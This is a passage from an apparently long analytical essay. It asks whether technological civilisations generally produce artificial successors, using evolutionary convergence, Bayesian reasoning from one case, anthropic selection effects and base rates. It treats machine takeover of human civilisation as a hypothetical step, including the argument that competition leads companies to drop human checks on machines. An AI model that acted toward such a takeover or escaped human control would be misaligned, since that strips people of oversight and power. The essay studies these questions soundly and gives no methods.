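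Societies can also be alike because they share ancestors. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs across hundreds of peoples in the 1880s, Francis Galton objected that societies which had inherited a custom from the same ancestors had not each invented it. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, addressed this problem by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of languages and estimating when traits had changed along its branches. They found that growing grain most likely preceded states, while intensive agriculture was as likely to result from states as to cause them. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that raised taxes. So some steps do tend to follow others, but the evidence comes from far fewer than 868 independent cases.

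All these societies were also human. Sandeford found that primary states had very similar structures. At Susa each larger settlement controlled 3.25 smaller ones on average, and in Hawai‘i, thousands of years later, the figure for administrative units was 3.36. He explains the regularity partly by the limits of human brains, which can keep track of only about 150 people. A species that could keep track of more might organise itself quite differently. Comparing eleven human societies can therefore teach us a good deal about humans but very little about other species.

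### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have long debated whether evolution would repeat itself. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould discussed the fossils of the Burgess Shale, which are about 508 million years old and include many body plans that have since disappeared. He thought luck had largely decided which lineages survived. If one could replay the tape of life, he wrote, evolution would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology*). *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains that he placed contingency between determinism and complete randomness, so scientists can explain the course of events afterwards but could never have predicted it.

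Simon Conway Morris, who had helped reinterpret the same fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. He collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. For example, octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes that work like cameras, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Conway Morris therefore expects something like human intelligence to evolve wherever life has enough time, though he suspects that suitable planets are very rare.

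Gould's supporters can point to innovations that appear only once in the history of life. The biologist Geerat Vermeij found that these are more common further back in time, according to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*. He attributed this to gaps in the fossil record, which can make a repeated innovation look unique. His explanation may well hold for events a billion years ago, but it cannot account for the single origin of industry. A second industrial revolution in the past few thousand years would have left mines, slag and ruined factories.

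Another explanation suits industry better, namely that the first case of an innovation may prevent later ones. Biologists usually interpret unique innovations as unlikely ones instead, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) examines the ability to live on light, which evolved in two very different ways, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a form of vitamin A. The study argues that organisms with these two systems filled the available niches, so any newcomer faced competitors with a long head start. This could make the ability rare even if it is not hard to evolve.

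British industry had a similar effect, because its exports and example reached other countries long before any of them could industrialise independently. Later societies would have copied industry whether the step was easy or hard, so there would be only one independent origin in either case. This weakens the argument that industry must be improbable because it arose once, but it does not show that industry is likely.

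Powell takes a middle position in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He accepts part of Gould's case because some supposed convergence is really parallelism, in which related lineages repeat a trait using machinery inherited from a common ancestor. In a project summary for the Templeton Foundation, he criticises arguments from convergence that overlook this difference. The eleven origins of farming are closer to parallelism, since every farmer had the same kind of hands and brain. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (2026) adds that species facing similar conditions are less likely to converge the more distantly related they are. Extraterrestrials would presumably not be related to us, although they would face the same physics.

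### Clever animals and cumulative technology

Powell nevertheless thinks that evolution regularly produces complex minds. The anthropologist Garry Chick, in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), names great apes, dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses among the animals that people consider intelligent. Octopuses are the most useful case because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, probably before either had much of a brain.

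None of these animals builds on its ancestors' inventions as people do. In *Biocultural Prerequisites for the Development of Advanced Technology*, Chick notes that several species use technology, but all of it except ours is very simple. Powell regards the abilities behind cumulative culture as contingent and probably very rare. The fact that only one of several clever lineages developed it supports him to some extent, but here too the first lineage to do so may have hindered others. Humans have nearly exterminated the other great apes and may have contributed to the disappearance of other human species.

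Drake and his colleagues originally gave a value of 0.01 to fc, the Drake equation's factor for technology. Drake later raised it to 1, although nobody had observed a second technological species in the meantime.

| Step | Known separate origins | Main limit on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cognition | Several animal lineages | All on one planet |
| Cumulative technology | One lineage | Humans may have removed competitors |
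| Farming | At least 11 regions | One species, one change of climate |
| States | Six to about a dozen | Some neighbours had contact |
| Writing | Three to five | Egypt and Rapa Nui are doubtful |
| Smelting metal | At least two | Origins within Eurasia are uncertain |
| Modern science and industry | One | Others copied the first case |
| Electronic computing | Several teams | Shared knowledge and parts |
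| Machines as able as people in every respect | None | Laboratories are still working on them |
| Takeover by machines | None | No trial has begun |
| Continuation without people | None | No trial has begun |

Repeated trials support the early part of the path, from farms to states, at least for creatures like us. The evidence for the step from cumulative culture to computers comes from only one history, and the trials provide no rate for construction, takeover or continuation. Eleven origins of farming don't show that technological development generally follows a fixed course, because we can't infer from the success of early steps how often later ones succeed.

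Earth may never provide independent trials of machine takeover. If countries handed power to machines at different times, an observer could compare them for a while, but the first machines to gain lasting control of a great power might soon control its neighbours too, or frighten them into banning such machines. Either way, the outcomes in later countries would depend on the outcome in the first.

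## What can be inferred from a single known case?

Human civilisation is only one case, and an unfinished one, but scientists can sometimes generalise safely from one sample. A chemist who finds that one pure piece of bismuth melts at 271 °C can be confident that all pure bismuth does so at the same pressure.

### Bismuth and wax

The chemist needs only one sample because she already knows that all samples of an element contain the same kind of atom, and that the melting point depends on how those atoms bond. The same reasoning fails for wax, because the word covers many different mixtures. If one candle melts at 60 °C, another may well melt at 50 °C. Both arguments generalise from one sample, so their form cannot explain why only the first works.

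*A Material Theory of Induction* (2022) argues that no general rule covers all induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones), and that each inference is justified by facts about its subject. A scientist can judge how risky an inference is by checking how well established those facts are.

The best-established facts that apply to all civilisations are physical. Silicon conducts electricity in the same way everywhere, so if engineers on Earth can build a machine as able as a person, engineers elsewhere could too, given similar materials and enough time. This supports Freitas's remark that extraterrestrials can do what we can do. Whether they would want such machines, and whether the machines would take over, depends on psychology and politics, which vary a good deal even among human societies. If competition led machines to take over one divided civilisation, for example, an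 observer would learn a lot about other divided civilisations but little about united ones.

One trial might be enough even without such knowledge, according to an argument that the physicist Edwin Jaynes made in 1968 and that Kipping and Lewis apply to astronomy in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024). In the argument, someone has a jar of an unknown compound and a row of beakers of water that differ slightly in temperature and other conditions. Jaynes expected the compound to dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or in almost none, because it would be a coincidence if such small differences decided the outcome. A single trial would then nearly settle what happens in the rest. Kipping and Lewis likewise expect life or a technological species to appear on nearly all planets or on almost none, and they think the argument holds even if conditions on the planets differ greatly.

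Human history gives some reason to doubt that social outcomes are so uniform. States arose without outside contact in six regions, and people invented writing in perhaps three or four of them. Like writing, artificial succession depends on what societies need and want, so it could also occur in an intermediate share of civilisations rather than in nearly all or almost none.

### One completed succession

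Let p be the share of technological civilisations that produce artificial successors, among those that last long enough. The succession claim is that p is greater than one half. Since nobody knows p, the calculation begins with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible values of p before any evidence comes in. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the spread of probability after the evidence:

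posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given value of p is true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose astronomers choose a civilisation at random, watch it until its outcome is clear, and see it produce successors. The likelihood of this observation equals p, the proportion of civilisations that produce successors, so it is 90 per cent if p is 0.9 and 10 per cent if p is 0.1.

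A flat prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable, and its mean is 1/2. Multiplying it by p and rescaling gives a posterior density of 2p, whose mean is

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

The mean is also the probability that the next civilisation the astronomers choose will produce successors. The succession claim is that p exceeds one half, and its probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) uses the same calculation to illustrate how weak such evidence is. Alice comes from Wales, but has spent her whole life in a prison cell and has never learned how many people live in any country. If she starts with a flat prior for the Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States, the fact that she is Welsh raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Her reasoning is correct,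 but the United States has about a hundred times as many people as Wales.

Humanity may be in Alice's position with regard to its star. Red dwarfs outnumber stars like the Sun by about five to one and last about 20 times as long on average. Kipping (2021), in *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, calculates that if intelligence develops slowly, and equally readily around both kinds of star, only about one intelligent species in a hundred should live around a star like the Sun. He finds chance an unsatisfying explanation and considers several reasons why red dwarfs might be unsuitable for complex life. But chance remains possible, and if humanity has an unusual star, its politics could be unusual too.

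A few more cases would allow a firmer inference. With a flat prior, n successes in n independent trials give p a mean of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The probability that p exceeds one half becomes 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, so four successes without a failure would bring it to about 97 per cent.

### A prior that allows for very rare events

Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of p may prefer a log-uniform prior. It gives the same probability to each factor of ten, so p is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in ten and 1. If the prior runs from one in a million to 1, its density is 1/(13.8p), where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million, and its mean is about 0.07.

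A completed success changes this prior much more than the flat one. The likelihood p cancels the 1/p in the density, which leaves a flat posterior with a mean of 0.5. If only one civilisation in a million produced successors, the astronomers would have had a one-in-a-million chance of choosing one that did, so a single success almost rules out such low values.

The lower limit of one in a million is arbitrary. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) proposes a prior for the probability that intelligence evolves at a suitable site that reaches down to 10 to the power of −10¹²², because nobody knows how many conditions intelligence requires and each further condition could make it much rarer. Lacki does not discuss succession, but if his prior is applied to it, the mean is only about 0.002. Seeing one randomly chosen civilisation produce successors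 would raise the mean to about 0.61, so people with very different priors would come much closer to agreement.

### The unfinished case

Human civilisation has had electronic computers for about 80 years and has not yet produced artificial successors, so the only known case is still incomplete. Doctors have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They keep those patients in the analysis without counting them as cured, because a patient who has survived for ten years is better evidence for a treatment than one who joined last month.

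The corresponding quantity for civilisations is F. Among all the civilisations that will ever produce successors, F is the fraction that have already done so 80 years after their first electronic computers. A civilisation can then lack successors at this age for two reasons. It may never produce any, which has probability 1 − p, or it may produce them later, which has probability p(1 − F). The likelihood is the sum of the two:

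(1 − p) + p(1 − F) = 1 − pF

With a flat prior, the mean of p becomes

(1/2 − F/3) / (1 − F/2)

If F is 0.4, the mean falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, and the probability that p exceeds one half falls from 50 to 44 per cent. The table compares this change with the effect of a completed success for several starting beliefs. Its figures are calculated from Bayes' theorem, not measured.

| Starting belief about p | Mean before | After one completed success | After an unfinished case with F = 0.4 |
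|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0.99 or 0.01, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Bowl-shaped: high near 0 and 1, density ∝ 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Flat between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Log-uniform from one in a million to 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Strongly pessimistic: density ∝ 1/p², from one in a million | 0.000014 | 0.07 | 0.000013 |

The top row resembles the chemist's reasoning about bismuth. She is already sure that nearly all the samples will behave alike, so one success raises her estimate from 0.50 to 0.98. Jaynes proposed the bowl-shaped prior for his beakers. The unfinished case has little effect on any starting belief in the table except the most extreme one, and people who disagreed before still disagree about as much.

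Even 0.4 is probably too high for F. If successions were spread evenly over the 1,000 years of Dick's timetable, only 8 per cent would happen within the first 80, and the mean would fall from 0.500 to 0.493. If no civilisation can go from its first computers to successors within 80 years, F is zero and the human case so far provides no evidence. The mean would drop below 0.40 only if F were above 0.75. The fact that humans have not yet produced successors is therefore almost no evidence against the claim that technological civilisations tend to do so.

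The evidence will grow stronger if people stay in charge. On Dick's timetable, F would be close to 1 in the 2940s, about 1,000 years after the first electronic computers. If humanity still had no successors then, the mean would have fallen from one half to about 1/3, a shift as large as the rise to 2/3 that a completed success would have caused.

### How far forecasts about the Earth can reach

Defenders of the succession claim may reply that the human case offers more evidence than the bare absence of successors, because AI is advancing quickly. Let q be the probability, in the light of everything known about AI, that machines will eventually succeed humanity. A completed succession would give a mean of 2/3 and a permanent failure a mean of 1/3. The mean for civilisations in general, starting from a flat prior, is therefore

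q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

Someone who is 90 per cent sure that machines will succeed humanity should thus be about 63 per cent sure that the same will happen to a randomly chosen civilisation elsewhere. Someone who is only 10 per cent sure about humanity should still be about 37 per cent sure about the other civilisation. Complete certainty that machines will succeed humanity would raise the figure to no more than 67 per cent.

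The formula assumes that what people learn about AI on Earth is relevant to other civilisations only through the outcome here. This is reasonable for evidence about particular companies, laws or leaders, but wrong for the discovery of a cause that operates everywhere. If researchers proved, for example, that no species could control a mind much more capable than its own, that would be evidence about every civilisation that built such minds, whatever happened on Earth.

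### If only those without successors can ask

The people who ask how common succession is belong to the civilisation they are using as evidence. The calculations so far do not account for this. They treat humanity as if someone had chosen it at random and happened to find it without successors.

*Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) uses an urn to show that what we can infer from a single case depends on how we came to observe it. The urn contains a large number of red and white balls in unknown proportions. In the first version, someone draws one ball and reports that it is white, which is a reason to think that white balls are common. In the second version, you are asleep while someone draws balls one after another, and you wake only when a white one appears. You are certain to see a white ball as long as the urn contains at least one, so seeing it is almost no evidence about their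 share. If the urn holds N balls, you learn only that the share is at least 1/N.

People who wonder how common life is are like the sleeper, because they could not exist on a planet without life. Balbi and Lingam calculate what their existence implies. Suppose the galaxy has only ten planets where life could begin. Someone with a log-uniform prior can then be 95 per cent sure that life begins on at least 1.5 per cent of such planets. If there are ten million, the bound falls to about one in ten million, because with that many planets even a very unlikely event would have happened somewhere, and observers would arise wherever it did. In either case, people who begin as firm optimists or pessimists change their minds very little.

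Succession reverses the sleeper's situation. Suppose people can ask how common it is only as long as machines have not taken over. Then everyone who asks will find that their own civilisation has no successors, whatever the value of p. To correct for this, one divides the probability of being without successors at this stage by the probability of being able to ask at this stage. On the assumption just made, the two are equal:

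(1 − pF) / (1 − pF) = 1

The likelihood is now the same for every value of p, so the posterior equals the prior. With a flat prior, the posterior mean returns from 0.46 to 0.50, and the slight evidence against the succession claim disappears.

The assumption that only biological beings still in charge can ask this question could be false. People might live on as well-treated pets of the machines, as in Butler's letter, and still discuss how common their fate was. In that case, finding ourselves in charge would be some evidence that such succession is not universal, because we might have found machines in charge instead. Machines might also ask the question. Our being biological would then be informative too, if we can treat ourselves as typical observers, which philosophers dispute.

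A machine successor could not count its own history as a completed success either. It could exist only in a civilisation that had produced successors, so it would be in the position of the sleeper who always wakes to a white ball. Astronomers on another planet who would have noticed the outcome either way could raise their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and so could people whose survival did not depend on the outcome.

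Kipping and Lewis give a useful way to recognise such problems. Earth's oceans are poor evidence that oceans are common on other planets, because people probably could not have evolved without surface water. Neptune is better evidence that planets like it are common. It does not seem to have affected life on Earth much, so astronomers had no special reason to find themselves near such a planet, and planets like it have turned out to be very common. We may be here to ask about artificial successors only because machines have not taken over yet, but our being here now does not depend on what machines do in the future. The outcome on Earth could therefore become good evidence, at least for someone who would be there to record it whichever way it went.

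### The precedent of life's origin

Astrobiologists have argued for decades about a better-studied single case, the origin of life on Earth. Life appeared within several hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists have inferred that it must begin easily, since otherwise it would have taken longer.

The physicist Brandon Carter challenged this kind of reasoning in *The Anthropic Principle and Its Implications for Biological Evolution* (1983). Observers can find themselves only on planets where every step needed to produce them succeeded in time. If evolution needs billions of years to get from microbes to observers, then any observers will find that life on their planet started early, even if life hardly ever starts at all. Carter also found it suspicious that intelligence took a large part of the Sun's lifetime to appear on Earth, since nothing in biology connects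 the pace of evolution to the lifetime of a star. He concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put numbers on the early start. They assume that life begins at random at an average rate of λ times per billion years on a planet that is ready for it. The likelihood of the Earth's history is then

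(1 − e^(−λ × Δt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λ × Δt₂))

Here Δt₁ is the longest time life can have taken to appear on Earth, according to the fossils and the date the planet became habitable. Δt₂ is the longest time it could have taken while still leaving people enough time to evolve. The numerator is the probability that life began as early as it did. Dividing by the probability that it began in time for us corrects for the fact that we could not have observed a later start.

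If λ is very large, the likelihood is close to 1, and if λ is very small, it is close to Δt₁/Δt₂. Life's early start therefore favours very frequent life over very rare life by a Bayes factor of about Δt₂/Δt₁. On cautious assumptions, life took up to 0.8 billion years to appear and could have taken up to 0.9, so the factor is only 1.1. On optimistic assumptions, it took at most 0.2 billion years and could have taken up to 3, so the factor is 15. Spiegel and Turner reach 300 only by supposing that life appeared within ten million years, for which there is no direct evidence.

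They then try three priors for λ. A prior that is flat in λ makes life almost certainly common, and one that is flat in the average waiting time, 1/λ, makes it almost certainly rare. In both cases, the posterior is nearly the same as the prior. The evidence visibly changes the result only with a log-uniform prior. Even then, with the optimistic dates, there is a 12 per cent probability that λ is below one per billion years, and that probability grows if the prior extends to lower rates. A second origin of life, on Mars for instance, would be far stronger evidence, provided that life had not spread from one planet to the other, because people had to find life on their own planet but not anywhere else.

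Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence as random processes and estimates their rates together. He takes the Earth to be habitable for complex life for about 5.3 billion years, of which 4.4 billion had passed before human intelligence appeared. Undisputed fossils favour a rapid origin of life over a slow one by a factor of at least 2.8, rising to 8.7 if one accepts disputed traces of carbon in older rocks. Our late arrival gives odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if the Earth's history started afresh. Kipping rightly calls this a weak preference, since starting from even odds it gives a probability of only 60 per cent.

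Some of these studies use different formulas, but Brewer and colleagues show that the formulas are compatible. One assumes that life has begun by now, while another also counts as evidence that observers exist at this point in the planet's habitable period. The same choice affects the result from the unfinished human case, which is 0.46 if the present absence of successors counts as evidence and 0.50 if it is treated as a precondition for asking the question.

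### What carries over to succession

The choice of prior matters at least as much for succession as for life. Spiegel and Turner criticise an earlier analysis by Lineweaver and Davis, which found strong evidence that life is common. That analysis in effect treated every probability of life arising within a billion years as equally likely at the outset. This hidden assumption, rather than life's early start, produced most of the result.

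A flat prior for succession hides an assumption of the same kind. Someone who claims to know nothing about construction, takeover or continuation could reasonably give each an independent flat prior. The mean probability of succession is then 1/8 rather than 1/2, and there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the probability exceeds one half. If people completed construction tomorrow, the mean would rise from 1/8 to 1/6. These figures are too low if the same pressures drive all three steps, but the estimate still depends heavily on whether someone claims ignorance about succession as a whole or about each step.

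Observation selection effects can make life look more common than it is and artificial succession look rarer. We could not have found ourselves on a lifeless Earth, so the presence of life here is weaker evidence that life is common than it seems. If we also could not have found ourselves already replaced by artificial successors, then the fact that we have not been replaced is weaker evidence that succession is rare.

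Astrobiologists also know roughly when the Earth became habitable, when life appeared and when the Sun will make complex life impossible. For succession, the only known date is that of the first electronic computers. Nobody knows how long the process takes or whether it becomes impossible after a certain time. Assuming a constant yearly rate is rough but usable for the origin of life, but it makes little sense for succession, because machines could not have taken over in 1950 and the danger presumably grows as they become more capable. F therefore depends on how the rate changes over time, which nobody has observed.

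Kipping's odds of 3 to 2 concern how often intelligence arises, so they cannot be used to estimate p, the share of existing technological civilisations that go on to produce successors. If technological civilisations are rare, there will be few successions, but p could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Spiegel and Turner remark briefly that radio technology came late on Earth and so may be rare in the galaxy, but this also affects the number of civilisations and not the share that produce successors. Kipping notes that his results cannot be used to infer how long civilisations last.

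### What one case can establish

One case proves that something is possible. The human brain proves that ordinary matter can support human intelligence, though not that engineers can build an equivalent. A completed succession on Earth would prove that all three steps are possible, but not that they are common, because, as with the urn, one success among N civilisations requires only that p be at least about 1/N.

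A single case can also refute a universal claim, but only if the claim has a deadline. MacGowan and Ordway set none, whereas Dick allows 1,000 years. Suppose that his "almost certainly" means 99 per cent. If humanity reached the limit without successors, Dick would have given that outcome a probability of 1 per cent, while someone who put p at one half would have given it 50 per cent, which is 50 times as high. The same outcome would be only weak evidence against the claim that p is 0.6. Its probability is 40 per cent if p is 0.6 and 60 per cent if p is 0.4, a factor of just 1.5.

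A single case is most useful for testing a mechanism. In 1919 British astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bent starlight during one eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted about twice the deflection that Newton's did, and the results favoured Einstein. The test did not require knowing what share of stars bend light, because the theory applied to all of them.

People can test the argument from competition long before any takeover. If it is right, companies should stop checking their machines' work after long periods without errors, and those that keep people in charge should lose ground to those that do not. Suppose a believer gives a 90 per cent chance that rivals will overtake a company that keeps people in charge, while a doubter gives 45 per cent. Each such company that is overtaken doubles the odds in favour of the believer, so five independent cases multiply them by 32, while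 each one that keeps its place divides them by 5.5. Researchers can observe thousands of companies, but because companies copy one another, they provide far fewer independent tests.

Such tests can give good reason to believe that rivalry leads people to hand power to machines, even before we know how the human case will end. They would support the same conclusion about other civilisations only if those civilisations are also divided.

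## Which base rates apply, and what do they give?

Nobody has seen a civilisation produce artificial successors, so any estimate of how often it happens depends mostly on the starting probability. Writers often base that probability on events that resemble succession in some way, such as the disappearance of the Neanderthals or the failure of past prophecies of doom. These events happened at very different rates, and choosing any one of them as the right precedent requires an argument.

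### One case, many classes

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and asked how likely he was to live to 61. Suppose 80 per cent of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, but only 20 per cent of fifty-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Smith belongs to both groups, and both frequencies are accurate. An insurer could look at Englishmen with tuberculosis instead, but Smith also has a job, a home town and a family history, which could narrow the class further. A class that took account of everything about him would contain only Smith, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

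Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as an objection to frequentism, the theory that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it also affects versions of the other main theories, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. He thinks the versions that escape it put so few limits on belief that it is unclear why the resulting probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

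Hájek proposes making every probability conditional. Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his real probability. Hájek concedes that this doesn't solve the insurer's practical problem, because the insurer still has to choose which probability to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a similar point about degrees of belief, where the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain them.

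Insurers can test several ways of grouping thousands of past customers and keep the one that best predicts deaths. Nobody can do this for civilisations, because there are no known outcomes to test the groupings against.

### Other humans and older forms of life

The table lists the precedents people use most often. The first two rates are simple counts, and both change if one defines the reference class slightly differently.

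| Class | Outcome counted | Rate | Likeness to succession | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of human that shared the Earth with *Homo sapiens* | They died out | 4 of 4 | Some met a more capable rival | They did not build their rival |
| Major evolutionary transitions | The older form no longer lives independently | About 3 of 8 | A new kind of unit arises from older ones | The new unit contains the old ones |
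| Technologies that replaced earlier ones | The old technology lost its main use | High in famous cases, but no full list exists | Cheaper or better machines spread | The old technology was never in charge |
| Inventions in general | The invention replaced its inventors as a species | 0 of many millions | People built them | Almost none could act without people |
| Jumps in economic growth | Growth became 60 to 250 times as fast | None, since the outcome defines the class | A new way of producing things spreads quickly | People ran the new economy too |
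| Predictions of replacement or doom | The prediction came true | Allegedly 0% | The subject is the same | The members are beliefs, not civilisations |

*Homo sapiens* once shared the Earth with at least four other kinds of human, all now extinct: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia, and two small species on islands in Indonesia and the Philippines. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our species settling in Europe. Archaeologists disagree about how much competition, a changing climate and small, inbred populations contributed. The two groups also had children together, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

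Laplace's rule of succession would turn four out of four into a probability of 5/6 for the next case. But the newcomer was the same species every time, so the four cases are closely connected. If they count as only one independent case, the probability falls to 2/3. There is also no proof that the two island species ever met ours. An earlier meeting may have gone the other way, since *Homo sapiens* lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but the human remains there from about 60,000 years ago are Neanderthal.

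The rate also depends on how closely related to us a species must be to count. Adding the seven living species of great ape, which have also shared the Earth with us, lowers the extinction rate to 4 out of 11. However, people now decide how much forest those seven species keep, so counting loss of control instead of extinction would still give a rate close to 100 per cent.

The fate of other human species and apes is useful evidence about takeover if we assume that a much more capable rival already exists and pursues its own ends. But a civilisation that builds machines has at least a chance to design them, choose their aims and switch them off, whereas Neanderthals could do none of these things with *Homo sapiens*.

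Major evolutionary transitions, in which independent units join into a larger one, are a gentler precedent. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight in 1995. The older forms in the first three seem to have vanished. These were free replicating molecules, unlinked genes, and organisms that used RNA both to store information and to run their chemistry. Biologists have to infer these changes because they happened so long ago. After the other five, the older form went on living independently. Bacteria still thrive alongside complex cells, single-celled organisms alongside animals, solitary insects alongside ants, asexual organisms alongside sexual ones, and other primates alongside people with language.

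The units that joined the larger whole usually survived but lost control. Human mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, keep only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for most of the proteins they need. The cell still depends on its mitochondria, so a merger of people and machines that followed this pattern would not count as succession.

It is doubtful whether people and machines will combine like this. Mitochondria and their host cells came to survive or die out together because each could reproduce only with the other. People can have children without machines, though machines still need people to build them.

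### Inventions, growth and prophecy

New technologies have often driven out old ones, as tractors did with farm horses. The rate depends on what counts as driving out. Electric light took over the main job of candles more than a century ago, but factories still make candles. It is also easy to forget the would-be replacements that nobody bought. Buyers, not the technologies, made these choices, so this reference class helps to predict which jobs machines will do, but not who will be in charge.

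No invention has replaced its inventors as a species, but this record is weak evidence about artificial successors. The United States alone has granted about 12 million patents, nearly all for things like hinges, dyes and corkscrews that could not have replaced anyone. Even nuclear weapons, which could destroy a civilisation, would not carry on after it. The relevant reference class is machines that can do everything their makers can do, and none is known to exist, so the class gives no base rate.

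The economist Robin Hanson uses rare changes in the growth rate as his reference class. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. After farming began, the number of farmers doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After industry began, the world economy doubled about every 15 years, which was 60 times faster again. Hanson suggests two earlier changes, involving the growth of brains and of the universe, but calls them very speculative.

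A further jump of the same size would reduce the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months, although Hanson writes "from a week to a month". He thinks the most likely cause would be machines that can do most mental work, because human time and attention are scarce throughout the economy. By his count, the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, compared with nine for hunting and seven for farming, so the next change might be overdue. If industry instead doubles 16 times, as brains did before humans appeared, the change would come around 2075.

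Two well-documented jumps give little basis for dating the next one. They are also changes in how fast an economy grows, not in who controls it. Hanson expects machines to do nearly all the work while people live on income from land and companies, so his forecast could come true without succession. The jump to farming is a less comforting precedent for those who own little, since farmers soon made up most of the world's population and took over most of the good land.

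Sceptics prefer to use failed prophecies as the reference class. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses an example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Taw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had dismissed the "Singularity", a rapid growth in machine intelligence. Taw grouped it with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that none had ever come true.

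A rate of zero is weaker evidence against predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The class also leaves out new worlds that did arrive. A commenter in *Meta question here*, part of the LessWrong discussion, prefers the class of enormous changes in society, which has many members. The discussion also includes the objection that 16-nanometre processors had never been mass-produced either, though factories began making them a few years later.

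Some predictions about machines have failed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such failures are a good reason to distrust short deadlines, but a weaker reason to doubt Dick's claim, which allows 1,000 years.

### What counts as a trial?

Laplace's rule can also produce a probability for something that has never happened. If an event has failed to occur in n trials, its probability on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The chance of another failure is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), then (n + 2)/(n + 3) on the trial after that, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, so the chance that the event occurs at least once in the next m trials is

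m / (n + m + 1)

Humanity is about 80 years into the 1,000 that Dick allows, which leaves 920. The table shows the chance of machine succession in that time for several kinds of trial. Dates and numbers are rounded, and the patent row assumes that the United States keeps granting 300,000 patents a year.

| One trial is | Trials so far | Chance on the next trial | Chance within 920 years |
|---|---|---|---|
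| A year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 | 1 in 200,002 | 0.5% |
| A year since farming began | 12,000 | 1 in 12,002 | 7% |
| A year since the first electronic computers | 80 | 1 in 82 | 92% |
| A US patent | 12 million | About 1 in 12 million | 96% |
| A civilisation whose outcome is known | 0 | 1 in 2 | Does not apply |

The same rule, applied to the same fact that machines have not replaced us, gives estimates from 0.5 to 96 per cent. The patent row is especially odd because each new invention is almost certain to be harmless, yet people patent so many that disaster is nearly inevitable under the rule.

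The low figures come from counting years in which succession was impossible. Stone Age hunters could not have built a superintelligent machine, so 200,000 years without one are no evidence about the next thousand. Counting from the first computers avoids this mistake, but Laplace's rule always gives the first trial a probability of one half. It therefore implies an even chance that machines would take over in their first year, which is implausible because they still needed people to plug in their cables.

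Any version that counts years also gives a probability that approaches 100 per cent over a long enough period, because the rule starts from a flat prior that gives no weight to the event being impossible. It therefore assumes that no civilisation keeps control for good, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Only the last row is about civilisations in general. The others estimate q, the probability that machines will eventually succeed humanity, or at least the part of that probability that falls within the next 920 years. By the earlier formula (1 + q)/3, values of q from 0.005 to 0.96 give a probability of 33 to 65 per cent for a randomly chosen civilisation elsewhere. This range is narrower than the range of q only because a single case, whatever its outcome, moves a flat prior so little.

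### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to repair Laplace's rule for AI. He asked when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He imagined a forecaster who had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI.

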